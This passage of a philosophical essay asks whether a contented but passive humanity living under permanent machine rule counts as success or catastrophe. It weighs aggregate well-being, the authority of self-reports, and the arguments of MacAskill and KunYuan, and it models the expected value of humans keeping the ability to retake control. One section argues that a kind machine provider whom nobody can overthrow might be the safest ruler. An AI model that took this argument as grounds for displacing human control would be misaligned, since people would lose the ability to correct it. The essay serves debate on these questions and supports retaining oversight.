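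If we add up well-being across all conscious beings, human passivity may matter very little to the total. Imagine ten billion passive people whose lives are worth 50 units each, and a trillion conscious machines whose lives are worth 60 each. The human lives make up about 0.8% of the total, so doubling their value by making people active would add less than 1%. This calculation assumes that machines can have good lives, and nobody knows whether they can. Bostrom has described an advanced society of machines in which nothing is conscious. On most theories of well-being, that society's achievements would be worth nothing to anyone in it.

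The addition also addresses a different question from the one about the ten billion. If participation is part of a good life, people who don't participate are missing that part however much a machine or a neighbour participates, though the future as a whole may still be excellent.

The divided population is a harder case, because it may be enough for some people to govern well, just as it is enough for some people to practice medicine well. But patients can refuse treatment, while a governing minority makes rules for everyone. The majority therefore needs some control over the minority, at least a vote and a real chance to join it. A majority with that control is no longer wholly passive, and most of the objection to the division disappears. Otherwise, it is in much the same position as the locked-in population, except that people are in charge instead of machines.

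### Who may judge people who don't complain

An outsider who told comfortable but passive people, unasked, that their lives were deficient might seem arrogant. Defenders of free choice would say that contented people are the best judges of their own lives.

The population's testimony about its own life deserves weight, but how much depends on what shaped it. If the provider brings up the children, chooses what everyone sees and adjusts both until nobody objects, the lack of objections mainly shows that the adjustment worked. The EA Forum page gives an extreme example, Bostrom's unconscious society, whose inhabitants might insist that their lives were worth living even though they had no conscious experience. Such testimony can therefore be wrong in principle, though this hardly shows that ordinary happy people are mistaken.

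In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed ranking pleasures by asking people who have tried both. By that test, the divided population's contentment is better evidence of flourishing than the locked-in population's, because some of its members may have tried both ways of living. But the people who choose to serve may be unusual, so their preferences might not be a good guide to everyone else's.

People alive before the machines take over have the most urgent need to judge whether a comfortable but passive population would be flourishing, because they decide whether a population locked into that life will ever exist. They can't consult that population first, and if they refuse to judge, they will still leave it with some arrangement.

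### Success or catastrophe

The case for calling the locked-in population a success begins with how well its people live. They are healthy, they love their families, and they have music, friends and rivers to swim in, perhaps for millions of years. Nobody starves or dies in a war. Hardly anyone in history has noticeably influenced civilisation's long-term course, and we don't think that made a medieval weaver's life a catastrophe. Each locked-in person has lost a share of control that was only one part in several billion. When people had control, they used some of it to enslave others and build nuclear weapons, so a kind provider that nobody can overthrow might be the safest ruler humanity could get.

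The weaver had more influence than this suggests, because she belonged to groups that could riot, emigrate or change their religion, and such acts did change the course of whole societies. A society in which nobody's vote counts has lost the ability to correct itself, even if each person has lost only one vote among billions. A defender of the passive society can still reply that this ability is worth having only if something needs correcting.

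One reason to call a comfortable but locked-in population a catastrophe is that it could do nothing about a mistake it discovered. Every past society was badly wrong about something, even though many of its members were content. If comfortable slave owners had made their arrangements permanent, they might have thought the result a success. People today are probably wrong about something too. MacAskill argues that committing now to any particular vision of the future would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for what he calls *viatopia*, a state in which many futures are still open and society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be.

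In an essay on what he calls "subjecthood death", KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, imagines people who continue to approve and sign everything but no longer form the judgments themselves. He writes that this would be "humanity ceasing to exist as the subject of its own future". He gives little evidence that it is happening across society, and "death" is a strong word for a condition in which people still fall in love and bury their parents. But unlike the worry about machines making mistakes, his objection would apply even if they never made any.

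We can separate MacAskill's worry from KunYuan's by supposing that the machines will always be kind, will notice moral mistakes as readily as people would have, and will correct them. MacAskill's worry then mostly disappears, but KunYuan's remains. A defender of the locked-in population says that nothing important is missing, while a critic says that people should be making this future themselves. They disagree about whether it matters who directs humanity's future when it goes equally well either way. Neither surveys nor cash trials could settle that, though someone who cares who directs her own life, even when others would direct it better, has some reason to think it matters.

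Outside the thought experiment, we cannot assume that machines will always treat people well. People who think control matters only for its results should therefore still compare the locked-in population with the resting one. Suppose that keeping the ability to resume control lowers the value of the future by 1%, that there is a 5% chance the provider will eventually ruin the future, and that people who could step in would prevent this 40% of the time. Keeping the ability would then save 2% of that value on average, twice what it loses. The result would be reversed if people were more than 1% likely to take back control for a bad reason and ruin the future themselves.
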